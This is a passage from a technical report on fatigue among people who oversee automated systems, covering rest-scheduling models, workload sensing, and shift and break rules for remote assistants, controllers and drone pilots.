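A long queue can be a reason to rest because Gupta and Srivastava assume that a rest takes less time, on average, than a task. A brief rest then adds less waiting than a slow task does, and it speeds up the tasks that follow. This ordering may not apply to a remote assistant who answers questions in 20 seconds and takes a ten-minute cooldown, because the rest is much longer than the task. Gupta and Srivastava's proof also relies on two properties of the solution that they saw in their calculations but had not proved.

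When the operator's state is low, the software never recommends rest. In the numerical example, it recommends skipping tasks until the queue is short. This is strange advice for someone who has had little to do, and it follows from the assumption that underused people work slowly. Skipping would also be dangerous if the task came from a car blocking a junction. For such requests, a designer would have to remove the option or penalize it heavily.

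### Which requests deserve the operator's attention

If an operator can answer only some requests before a cooldown, the order of requests matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a response to a US government consultation in which Microsoft proposes escalating only actions that are uncertain or could have a large impact. This reduces the number of requests but does not determine which of two important ones comes first.

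*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several AI agents that direct their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager would accept. It can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. An agent that has asked can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

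Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failures

chance that the next search succeeds = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* at 80% and *α* at 50%, the chance of finding the answer is 40% for the first search, 33% for the second and 25% for the third. At some point, interrupting the person is better than searching again. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works.

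The best order for the operator to answer questions in depends on all the waiting questions together. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each agent separately can always find this order. Their method calculates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the operator. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

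The person in this model is available at random moments, always answers correctly and never tires. With a cooldown, however, the software knows in advance when it will start and roughly how long it will last. Agents could use the time to search records and finish independent work, which might remove some questions before the reviewer returns. For future research, Turan suggests escalating actions according to how much a review would help, given how much attention the reviewer has left.

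### What the formulas leave out

The theorem assumes that tasks arrive at regular intervals, but Savla and Frazzoli report that their results also hold when the gaps between tasks vary at random, provided the gaps are independent. The gaps were not independent after the San Francisco power failure, because one event made many cars request help at once. The theorem also does not guarantee quick answers, because a bounded queue can still be very long.

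When Savla and Frazzoli dropped the assumption that all tasks are identical, they proved that the operator could complete more tasks, and suggested repackaging work into pieces that are as unequal as possible. The result, which they describe as surprising, depends on the assumption that *x* affects an operator's speed only at the start of a task. In their most extreme example, one task in 200 is enormous. On their curve, an operator who starts it in the best state works for about 71 minutes without slowing down, then needs less than three minutes of rest. A real operator would probably slow down during such a task, so employers should not bundle work based on this result.

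Speed is also a poor measure of accuracy. The mammogram readers in England and the X-ray screeners in the hour-long test both became quicker as they worked. An employer that put their handling times into the model would conclude that they should never rest. That may have been right for them, because they kept finding cancers and weapons at about the same rate. But a programmer who has started to approve commands without reading them also becomes quicker, and the model would count this as an improvement. Srivastava and colleagues' design avoids this mistake because it calculates the chance of a correct decision from the time the operator spends on it.

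The theorem assumes that every task can wait, so it doesn't cover emergencies, but the utilisation equation does. Suppose the operator at 0.90 has rested for six of the 12 minutes, lowering *x* to 0.74, and then has to spend eight minutes dealing with a collision. That work raises *x* to 0.80, so the remaining cooldown becomes 8.6 minutes instead of 6.2. Software that updates *x* continuously makes this adjustment without a special rule.

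The cooldown formula also leaves out the quality of the fallback. It gives 12 minutes whether a skilled colleague or a poor classifier takes over. An employer would have to check the result against the break-even rule, and might have to shorten the cooldown if the fallback misses too much.

### Models without recovery

Two of the most recent models of reviewer fatigue are no use for choosing a cooldown, because their reviewers never recover during a session. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who has handled 45 requests catches 60% of dangerous requests, and would catch the same share after a pause of ten minutes or two hours. If this load of 45 decayed with a time constant of 30 minutes, a ten-minute pause would reduce it to about 32 and raise the catch rate to about 86%.

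Zhang and colleagues made the same choice for FALCON and reset the expert's fatigue only between sessions, as if the expert had slept. This kept short-term recovery from complicating their study of how fatigue should affect the division of work.

In both models, sending requests elsewhere for ten minutes can still help, but only because requests that the person never sees do not add to fatigue. Neither model can show a benefit from rest itself, so the absence of one in their results is not evidence that rest fails.

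### How much the time constant matters

The 30 minutes in the worked example is an assumption. Published examples use much shorter values, such as the 300 seconds used for the table of thresholds. With that value and a threshold of 0.60, a cooldown could last at most about two and a half minutes. The mathematical case for enforced idling therefore mostly applies to pauses of seconds or a couple of minutes, which are much shorter than the ten-minute breaks employers usually have in mind.

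The next table shows the computed cooldown for the two interventions in the worked example, each begun at 0.60, with three different time constants.

| Time constant | After 6 minutes of work | After 42 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 2.6 min | 5.0 min |
| 30 min | 3.4 min | 12.2 min |
| 60 min | 3.7 min | 17.4 min |

A wrong time constant has little effect on the cooldown after a short intervention, but after a long one it could make the cooldown several times too long or too short.

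Siew (2011), in *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues*, tested the threshold rule in a pilot study at MIT. Participants answered multiple-choice verbal analogy questions, such as which pair of words has the same relationship as "color" and "spectrum". They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one. For the first 30 minutes, software released questions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in turn and recorded each person's speed and errors. It then chose a threshold for each person based on whether load seemed to affect their speed or their accuracy more.

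Siew reports that the results confirm that controlling workload can improve performance. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, describe their evidence from human operators as preliminary. The pilot could not show how long people take to recover, because Siew chose a time constant of 150 seconds instead of estimating one. A longer value would have made *x* change too slowly for a 45-minute experiment. The thresholds also rose during the session, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, so practice, tiredness or harder questions could have looked like effects of load. Siew fitted each person's curve to three averages, and a curve of that kind passes through any three points exactly, so the fit did not test its shape.

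### An experiment to measure recovery

A better experiment would vary the length of rest. Remote assistants could work at a steady, demanding pace for an hour, then rest away from their desks for 0, 3, 10, 20 or 40 minutes while colleagues took their requests. Each assistant would try each length on a different day, in random order. After each rest, they would all receive a similar set of requests, including some with known answers.

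Srivastava and colleagues propose mixing in "control tasks" of this kind to keep the operator model up to date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends planted errors and suggests tracking how often users disagree with the agent. Disagreements are easier to collect, but they could become rarer because the agent has improved.

If the miss rate rises in proportion to *x*, then after a rest of *r* minutes

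miss rate = rested rate + (tired rate − rested rate) × e^(−*r*/*T*)

Half the benefit of a rest should appear after 0.69 × *T* minutes, where *T* is the time constant. Suppose assistants miss 15% of planted errors without a rest and 10% after a very long one. If they miss 12.5% after seven minutes, *T* is about ten minutes. If the miss rate doesn't change with the length of the rest, there is no recovery from which to estimate *T*.

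The experiment should also vary how long operators work beforehand, because the utilisation equation uses the same time constant for tiring and recovering, and people may do one much faster than the other. A model of an operator who took an hour to tire and five minutes to recover would need two time constants. So might a model of one who recovered quickly but tired again almost at once, as the participants in the reaction-time experiment seemed to do.

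Such an experiment would have to be large. To distinguish a miss rate of 15% from one of 10% by the usual statistical standards, a centre would need nearly 700 planted errors for each length of rest, or about 3,400 for all five. Planted errors have to be rare, so a centre with 70 assistants might put only one among the first 20 requests after each rest, and would then need about 50 rests from each assistant. The centre could get an answer much sooner from handling times, but they would show how quickly assistants recover their speed rather than their ability to catch mistakes.

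## Using the operator's measured state to trigger relief

The utilisation equation gives the same cooldown to everyone who has done the same work. After 42 minutes on a collision, an assistant who slept badly would get the same 12 minutes as a colleague who slept well. An alternative is to estimate each operator's state from their body, voice or behaviour, and give relief when it worsens. Researchers have tried this in simulators, usually by having software take over some of the work rather than letting the operator rest. The results are promising, but the experiments are small and the estimates are still unreliable.

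### What each signal responds to

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes three triggers for relief: an event such as an emergency, a drop in performance, or a change in the operator's body. An event trigger assumes that everyone finds the same event hard. A performance trigger tends to come late because the operator is already impaired when it activates. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) adds that people who supervise highly automated systems may do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. Body signals are always available but harder to interpret.

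| Signal | What it mainly reflects | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How demanding the work felt | Poor memory, or reluctance to admit strain |
| Pupils and blinks | Mental effort, which widens the pupil | Changes in light |
| Heart rate and its variability | Effort and stress | Physical movement, caffeine |
| EEG (brain activity) | Effort and alertness | Blinking, talking and moving |
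| Voice | How much and how forcefully the operator speaks | Silence |
| Response time | How quickly the operator deals with requests | Careless answers, which are also quick |
| Platform logs | The demands of the situation | Differences between a fresh operator and a tired one |

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration out of 100, and researchers average the six ratings. Filling it in would disrupt the work, so people do it afterwards, which is too late to trigger relief. A single rating every 30 seconds is fast enough but adds 120 interruptions an hour. People also neglect such reports. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) mentions a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base during which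 even the researchers taking part struggled to complete short reports on their own condition.

An EEG doesn't require the operator to answer questions, but a rise in theta activity can mean either effort or drowsiness. Alpha activity helps tell these apart, since it usually falls with effort and rises with drowsiness. Blinks also produce electrical activity in the theta band, so Aricò and colleagues used an electrode on the forehead to detect blinks and remove their effect from the EEG.

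### Why the signals disagree

A person can keep up their performance for a while by trying harder, in which case effort rises before mistakes do. If they give up, effort falls and mistakes increase. A questionnaire, a heart monitor and an error count can therefore all be accurate and still give conflicting readings of the person's state.

Task scores and workload measures did not change together in a US Army experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once under different forms of automation. Scores on the radio task ranged from 41 to 77 depending on the form of automation, partly because software sometimes did the task. Yet average NASA-TLX workload ratings differed by less than three points, and neither pupil size nor heart rate variability changed significantly. Heart rate variability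 was averaged over each ten-minute session, which could have hidden short bursts of effort.

The test conditions also made measurement easier. The aviators had gone without caffeine for 16 hours, and the team recorded a separate resting baseline for each of the two screen layouts because the layouts differed in brightness. It would be harder to measure a remote assistant who drinks coffee and sits near a window.

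### From baseline to relief and back

A system that responds to the operator's state works in a loop. Aricò and colleagues built one for 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse, and it worked as follows:

1. To set a baseline, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing an EEG cap.
2. Software then estimated the student's workload during the main task from overlapping two-second stretches of brain activity, with a new stretch eight times a second.
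3. It compared the estimate with a threshold from the student's own calibration.
4. Above the threshold, the radar display became simpler. It showed only critical alarms, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector and highlighted the one calling on the radio.
5. When the estimate fell below the threshold, the normal display returned.

Each student worked two 15-minute sessions, one with this help available and one without. Aricò and colleagues report that the help came on mostly when traffic was heavy and that it reduced the students' workload.

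In a cooldown, the fourth step would be to hold back requests. The fifth, restarting them, would need more care because an operator's estimated workload may fall within seconds of stopping, long before the operator has recovered. The rule would need a minimum rest or, like a load-based rule, a threshold for restarting that is lower than the one for stopping. The baseline also matters, because a system calibrated on an operator who arrives exhausted would treat exhaustion as normal.

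### Giving a drowsy controller more to do

Di Flumeri and colleagues used a similar loop to give operators more work. In their study, 14 professional controllers supervised a simulated airport approach in which software issued most of the commands. When EEG and eye-tracking data suggested that a controller's vigilance had fallen, the system lowered the level of automation, so the controller had to do more by hand, such as formally accepting each aircraft.

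The team reports that vigilance declined during the session with constant high automation and that the adaptive system kept controllers more involved. Performance and the controllers' own ratings were consistent with the EEG. Adaptive automation is a remedy for passive fatigue, which a cooldown could make worse.

### Help for overloaded drone operators

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people operated a simulated drone swarm. They had to read messages, search zones for vehicles and neutralise the ones they found. Software combined physiological and behavioural data into a five-level workload score.

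At level 4, high workload, the display flashed unread messages and zones without drones. At level 5, overload, the software also did some of the work. It marked possible targets on the map, sent drones to empty zones and carried out the inspections needed to lock on to a vehicle.

Participants handled messages significantly better and detected a larger share of the vehicles than people in an earlier experiment who had no such help, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at high workload but not significantly less in overload, the level for which the strongest help was meant. Rauffet suggests that the task limited the benefit, because each vehicle a participant found created more work.

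The participants were not randomly assigned to have help or go without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. All three experiments, by Aricò, Di Flumeri and Rauffet and their colleagues, compared a system that adapted with one that did not, so the same help given at random times might have worked as well. To test whether measuring the operator matters, researchers could give a second group the same amount of help at times copied from the first group's sessions. If the first group did better, the difference would be due to the timing.

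### Forecasting workload a few minutes ahead

Performance may already have fallen by the time a system detects overload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) tried to forecast workload one, two and four minutes ahead. Such forecasts could give an operator time to finish a case before handing over.

The study's 64 participants supervised a simulated drone for 52.5 minutes while the number of tasks changed every 7.5 minutes. They wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, armbands, motion sensors and a microphone. Software estimated seven kinds of workload, including cognitive, visual and auditory, and a neural network used recent estimates to predict later ones.

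The table shows the correlation between the forecasts of overall workload and the reference values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The second column shows the correlation for a forecast that assumes workload will not change.

| Forecast | No change assumed | Using the last 30 seconds | Using the last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute ahead | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2 minutes ahead | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
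| 4 minutes ahead | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Oddly, the four-minute forecast in the last column is slightly better than the two-minute one. Giolando and Adams attribute the four-minute forecast's strength to a pattern in the data that repeats about every four minutes. The network may therefore have learned the timing of the experiment, and a remote assistant's requests may not follow a regular pattern.

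The reference values are another weakness because they came from IMPRINT, a program that calculates workload from the tasks a person is supposed to be doing at each moment. A forecast that matches them therefore predicts the demands of the schedule, but does not show whether a particular person was struggling or about to miss something.

### Estimating workload from speech

Many operators already use a microphone, which is much less trouble to wear than an EEG cap. Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) analysed speech in five-second windows in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*. Their software measured speaking rate, loudness, pitch and how much of each window contained speech, and a neural network used these measurements to estimate speech workload. They used recordings of 30 people supervising a simulated drone and 18 people working alongside a robot.

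They tested the software on the same people on a different day, on new speakers and on a different kind of task. In every case the estimates barely tracked IMPRINT's values, with an overall correlation below 0.1. Fortune and colleagues attribute much of this to IMPRINT's assumption that people would speak at fixed times, when in fact they answered late, missed calls or talked to themselves.

They therefore repeated the analysis using only the moments when IMPRINT and the software agreed on whether the person was speaking. For new people, the typical error fell from 330% of the average workload to 25%. It was 12% in the busiest condition but 113% in the quietest. This filter makes the software look better than it is, because both methods automatically score silence as zero and the remaining silent moments therefore count as perfect estimates. Fortune and colleagues conclude that their method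 works across people and tasks, but the unfiltered results don't support this.

Even an accurate version would have limited use because it estimates only the workload of speaking, so a programmer who silently reviews an agent's commands would always score zero.

### Offering relief or imposing it

When a system determines that an operator needs relief, it can either suggest relief or provide it automatically. Vogl and colleagues tested both. They thought turning noisy body signals into reliable actions was not yet technically feasible, so they used IMPRINT to determine when an aviator needed help.

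In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest handing a task to the software or taking one back, and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, the software moved tasks without the aviator's approval. The team also varied the display. A transparent version showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, while an opaque one showed only the switches. Each aviator worked ten minutes under all four combinations.

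During each session, the screen froze and the aviators answered questions about the current state of the tasks (perception), what had been going on (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). The first three rows of the table give the average scores, from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
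| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The clearest result is that aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handoffs. Some of this may come from the questions, since one asked which tasks had been automated and people are likely to remember a switch they made themselves. But the aviators' perception scores were lower when they controlled the handoffs, perhaps because deciding took some of their attention.

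Vogl and colleagues also report more trust with voluntary handoffs, based mainly on aviators spending less time watching the fuel task while the software ran it. But the software was designed to score only about 80% on that task, so watching it was reasonable. The aviators' own trust ratings did not differ significantly.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays made multitasking and projection worse, but their published averages show the opposite. They also conclude that transparency increased workload, and they recommend opaque displays as the default. Unless the averages are mislabelled, this study is not a sound basis for hiding the system's reasoning.

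The results give some support to offering operators a cooldown instead of imposing one. Operators who can choose when to rest can finish a case first and will know what they have handed over. But fatigue can build up without operators noticing, and a tired person may refuse a rest they need. The study could not test this because the aviators were alert and worked for only ten minutes at a time. As a compromise, a system could let operators postpone a cooldown once or twice before it becomes compulsory.

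### A submarine as a sensor of its crew

Body sensors are impractical in many workplaces. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, argue that body sensors on a submarine would be invasive and fragile, and would need recalibrating at every change of watch. They propose estimating the crew's workload from data the submarine already records.

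Their example is a sailor on a submarine who tracks nearby vessels, plans the use of weapons and also watches a display of cyber alerts from nearly a thousand devices. The system would rate the sailor's workload as high if the submarine was tracking more than 15 vessels, had made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour or was at periscope depth. It would rate the workload as low when the submarine was deep or running a training exercise.

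For each alert, the software would choose one of four actions: handle it automatically and log it, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the alert to experts on shore. As the sailor's workload rose, fewer low-value alerts would reach them.

Busy periods can also be dangerous, so the proposal includes a separate estimate of exposure to cyberattack. An open communications link, for example, would make the system more likely to alert the sailor even if it didn't add to their workload. The designers left out some signals that an attacker could influence, such as how often the display changes, because an intruder might otherwise be able to stop alerts by making the sailor look busy.

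Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this. They describe the thresholds as candidates that need calibration. Their central claim, that such data can predict when human review gets worse, is presented as a hypothesis. It would be fairly easy to test, since the submarine already collects the data and researchers would only need to add planted alerts.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the system would measure the demands on the whole room, so it would give the same reading for a sailor starting a watch and one who had been awake for 20 hours. That makes it closer to counting tasks than to measuring a person's state, though it does count work that a log of interventions would miss. Waymo could do something similar with data on power cuts or heavy traffic.

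### False alarms

Laboratory systems that combine several body signals can classify workload with better than 90% accuracy, according to research that Conklin and colleagues cite. Even at about that accuracy, most alarms can be false when overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and a system detects 90% of the overloaded minutes but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag about 22 overloaded minutes and 46 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

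The harm from triggering relief when the operator doesn't need it depends on the type of relief. Flashing an unread message does little harm, but hiding alarms from a controller who could have handled them is riskier. A needless cooldown sends requests to the fallback even though the operator doesn't benefit from the rest.

The system could wait for three flagged minutes in a row before acting. If its errors were independent, only one ordinary three-minute stretch in 1,000 would trigger relief. But errors probably come in clusters, since an operator who has just run up the stairs will have a raised heart rate for several minutes. Waiting also delays relief for operators who need it.

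### A tired operator who looks calm

Low readings can be as misleading as high ones. Rauffet also studied fighter pilots in a realistic simulator and classified their tasks by heart rate and pupil size. Landing was the only task classified as low workload, although other studies have found that workload rises during landing. Rauffet suggests that fatigue after combat had narrowed the pilots' pupils. The pilots also hesitated more on the radio during landing.

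A system that treated those readings as spare capacity would have sent the pilots more work. A similar problem could arise with Di Flumeri and colleagues' system if exhaustion caused the low vigilance, because the system always responds by giving the operator more to do.

Combining body signals with a record of recent work would help determine what kind of relief an operator needs. An operator who seems drowsy after an hour of constant requests probably needs rest, while one who seems drowsy after an hour with no requests may benefit more from a different task. If the operator slept badly, neither may be enough, and someone else should take over.

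### Relief at the worst moment

A system that waits for signs of overload will tend to remove operators during a surge, when their colleagues can least spare them. During the San Francisco power outage, many of Waymo's assistants might have reached the overload threshold within minutes of each other. Even on an ordinary day, an assistant who leaves in the middle of a case forces a colleague to start it over.

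This objection is strong against removing operators automatically but weaker against other kinds of relief. During a surge, the system could hold back only routine questions, as in the submarine proposal, and postpone full cooldowns until the queue is shorter. Reliable forecasts would help most, because a manager with a few minutes' warning could call in more staff before anyone was overloaded.

### Privacy and pay

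Data on an operator's heart, eyes or brain may reveal things unrelated to oversight, such as an illness. Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge that workers may fear employers will use monitoring to evaluate them and get rid of some. They recommend introducing monitoring gradually, being open about it and using it mainly to support people.

Openness alone does not stop an employer from changing its mind later. A firmer safeguard would be to process the signals on the operator's own equipment, delete the recordings and send the dispatch software only the operator's availability. Managers could then use only the number of cooldowns in an appraisal, and the employer could agree to ignore that too. Using platform logs avoids collecting medical data, but a log of every answer and its timing is still a detailed record of someone's work.

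Operators also have a reason to hide fatigue if relief costs them money. An assistant paid for each answer would lose a sixth of an hour's pay with every ten-minute cooldown. Operators could give false answers on a questionnaire, loosen a sensor or rush through requests to keep their response times low. Rushing is the most dangerous of these because it makes oversight worse while making the operator appear less tired.

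Paying operators in full during cooldowns would remove most of the incentive to hide fatigue, though some might then pretend to be tired. A faked cooldown wastes ten minutes of pay and sends a few requests to the fallback, whereas hidden fatigue leaves a tired person in charge of every request until the end of the shift.

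## Duty limits, breaks and staffing in practice

Relieving operators based on body signals is still mostly experimental. Employers and regulators rely more on rosters, compulsory breaks and limits on hours. Each rule suits a particular problem: too little sleep, too many hours on duty, too long paying attention without a break, or too many requests at once. A rule that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

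Suppose a remote assistant gets up at 8 a.m. and starts an eight-hour night shift at 11 p.m. The assistant will have been awake for 17 hours by 1 a.m. and for 23 by the end of the shift. *Summary Final Report for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Air Carrier Operations* (Nesthus, Fercho and colleagues, 2021), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that more than 17 hours awake impairs performance about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. An eight-hour limit on shifts would not help this assistant and a ten-minute break would do little, but a nap before work might help.

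### Waymo's programme for test specialists

Waymo's test specialists, whom transport firms employ on its behalf, sit behind the wheel of development cars and take over when necessary. Waymo developed a fatigue programme partly because employees fell asleep in its early tests, and Favaro and colleagues recommend the programme to the rest of the industry. Its 20 measures aim to prevent, detect and respond to fatigue. The programme covers people in test cars, so it is not evidence of how Waymo treats its remote assistants.

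Prevention starts with training in sleep habits and the signs of fatigue. If a specialist's shifts have to change, Waymo recommends starting them later each day, for example by two hours, because people tend to sleep worse when shifts move earlier.

Specialists also fill in a short survey when they start or resume supervising. They rate how sleepy they have felt over the last five minutes, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). Specialists who report a 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") should consider an extra break and then retake the survey. If the break has not helped, a supervisor can step in or give them work off the road. Waymo advises employers not to use the survey to judge performance, since that would encourage people to overstate how alert they are.

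During the drive, a camera tracks the specialist's eyes and head. If the software detects fatigue, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends the video to several people, who independently rate the specialist on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or more is a sign of the fourth level, "very drowsy". At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in two seconds.

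The raters also check specialists whom the software has not flagged. They aren't told which videos it flagged, so its assessment can't influence theirs. If one rater sees serious fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts immediately and other raters confirm the rating afterwards. Acting first makes sense when a false alarm means only a phone call or an extra break.

The response can be a break, some exercise or a conversation. In serious cases, someone collects both the specialist and the car.

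All the programme's numerical limits concern signs of fatigue. Favaro and colleagues set no maximum shift length and no fixed interval between breaks, and a specialist's number of recent interventions does not trigger a break. They acknowledge that most research on these measures of fatigue studied other tasks, and that several measures still need testing on people who supervise advanced automation, so they recommend using several overlapping measures rather than relying on one.

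### A second person in the car

Waymo found that having a second specialist was an unreliable protection against fatigue. The second person sits to the side, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may have other work to do. In listening sessions, specialists said they took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and they were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to. They also timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some assumed all was well until their colleague spoke up.

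These findings concern how well one person detects another's fatigue, not how well a second person spots dangers on the road. Uber lost that second person watching the road when it removed the second operator from its test cars before the Tempe crash.

### Giving specialists something to do

Waymo also tries to keep specialists from getting bored. They can comment on the car's driving or label what they see. If they have not interacted with the car for a while, it can play a spoken question, for example about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they miss the question, a second one may follow, and if they miss that too, support staff may call them. Specialists may ignore any question if answering would be unsafe.

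The trigger resembles that of a load-based cooldown, but the system responds to low load by adding work instead of reducing it. Favaro and colleagues justify this partly with the inverted U, which is weak support. They also cite experiments in which such tasks briefly improved drivers' performance. Because the benefit was short-lived, the questions recur throughout a drive.

CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) lists duties that safety operators in Singapore have besides watching the road, including learning left-hand drive and giving feedback on the vehicle's performance. The feedback is similar to the comments that Waymo's specialists make. Giving it could help against passive fatigue if operators can do so without looking away from the road.

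### Shifts in remote assistance

Two companies described their remote assistants' hours in detail when they answered Senator Markey's questions in early 2026.

| | Aurora | May Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Day and night | Mostly between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
| Time from start to finish | 12 hours | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| Breaks | Lunch and additional breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
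| If an assistant is too tired | Can report it and take time off | Must stop work immediately |

Aurora's assistants alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, which averages 42 hours a week. They have plenty of time to recover between runs of shifts. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022), a review of 96 publications on shift work, cites several studies in which people needed two days off to recover from a run of long shifts. They may need three after night shifts.

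The long shifts themselves are harder to defend. Terenzi and colleagues cite an estimate that incidents are twice as likely in 12-hour shifts as in 8-hour ones, with particular concern about nights. The number of consecutive days seems to matter less. In another analysis they describe, the risk was 17% higher on the fourth consecutive day shift than on the first. Most of this evidence comes from other jobs, so the figures may not apply to people who advise trucks. Twelve-hour shifts also give staff more days off, and a centre that never closes needs two handovers a day instead of three.

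May Mobility's rule is aimed at continuous attention, but it also requires extra staff. Assistants work for 6 hours 55 minutes of the 8 hours 15 minutes, or 84% of the time, so a company would need about 84 people on site to keep 70 at their desks. Waymo's figure of 70 assistants on duty may overstate how many can answer at a given moment, if it includes people on break.

Keeping 70 desks staffed day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At Aurora's average of 42 hours, that means 280 employees, before any allowance for breaks, holidays or illness.

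Waymo can also reduce night work by using overseas staff. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) lists four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. When it is 3 a.m. in Phoenix, it is 6 p.m. in the Philippines, so staff there could cover American nights without losing sleep. Senator Markey's office objects to overseas staff because of slower connections, foreign driving licences and weaker legal oversight. Those objections may be sound, but moving all the jobs to the United States would put more people on night shifts. The team that handles collisions is already entirely American, so its members have to work nights when the cars run overnight.

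Motional and Nuro described fatigue policies or training to the senator but gave no shift lengths. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. The share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A break after every 50 requests would now follow a very different kind of work, even if the number of requests had stayed the same. An employer that schedules breaks by number of requests should review the rule whenever the software changes.

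### Air traffic controllers

Terenzi and colleagues write that differences in airspace, traffic, time of day and local requirements "make it impossible to standardize the frequency and duration of a break" for air traffic controllers. Findings also vary on how long people can work before their performance declines. In some studies of supervisory work, performance fell after 20 to 30 minutes, and in others only after two hours. Nesthus and colleagues describe a study of controllers' brain activity in which the decline came at around 70 minutes.

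This is a good argument against a single ideal break, but it does not rule out a maximum time at the screen. A regulator could set a maximum for every control centre and let the busiest centres choose a shorter one. The European rule for X-ray screeners already works as a general maximum, although bags arrive faster at some airports than at others.

Research on controllers also shows that load-based rules can miss fatigue. In a study of real shifts, 13 controllers felt most tired at night, when they had fewer aircraft to manage, and least tired in the evening, when they had the most. A cooldown based only on load would have given them rest in the evening but not at night. The sample is small and the controllers rated their own fatigue, but in another study, military drone crews also showed less fatigue on evening shifts than on day or night shifts. Load still matters, because a study of 57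 controllers found that heavy traffic and fatigue together made errors more likely.

Much of the night-time fatigue comes from lost sleep. Some American controllers have worked two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a night shift in a row. Each change of shift type makes the next shift start sooner, which leaves less time for sleep. In one study, controllers on this roster slept about 8 hours before the afternoon shifts, 5 before the morning shifts and only 2.4 before the night shift. Even on a roster without a night shift, controllers slept only about 6 hours before their last two morning shifts.

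Shorter shifts do not solve this problem. Schroeder and colleagues compared 26 controllers on eight-hour shifts with 26 on ten-hour shifts, and the two groups performed equally well over the first four days. The eight-hour group's performance then fell on the fifth shift, which was at night and followed less than four hours of sleep. To prevent that decline, an employer would have to change the order of the shifts.

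Actual rosters vary widely. In a 2006 comparison of 13 air traffic organisations, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, found rosters ranging from three days on and three off in Australia to five on and two off in the United States. Terenzi and colleagues attribute some of the variety to national law and culture. An organisation's use of a roster is therefore weak evidence that the roster suits the work.

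### Drone pilots

The US armed services apply the same limits to drone pilots as to pilots on board an aircraft. Nesthus and colleagues summarise the rules in force when they wrote.

| Service | Longest day for one pilot | Limit over a longer period | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 12 hours | 56 flight hours in 7 days | 12 hours off before duty |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 6.5 flight hours | 30 flight hours a week | A chance to sleep 8 hours in every 24 |
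| Coast Guard | 10 hours from land, 8 from a ship | 80 flight hours in 14 days | 10 to 24 hours off between duties |

Some of these figures are recommendations, and the Army leaves the details to its commanders. The daily figures are not strictly comparable, because the Navy counts time in flight and the others count longer periods of duty. But the weekly figures all count flight hours, and the Air Force allows nearly twice as many as the Navy. The limits would probably be closer if they came from a shared understanding of fatigue.

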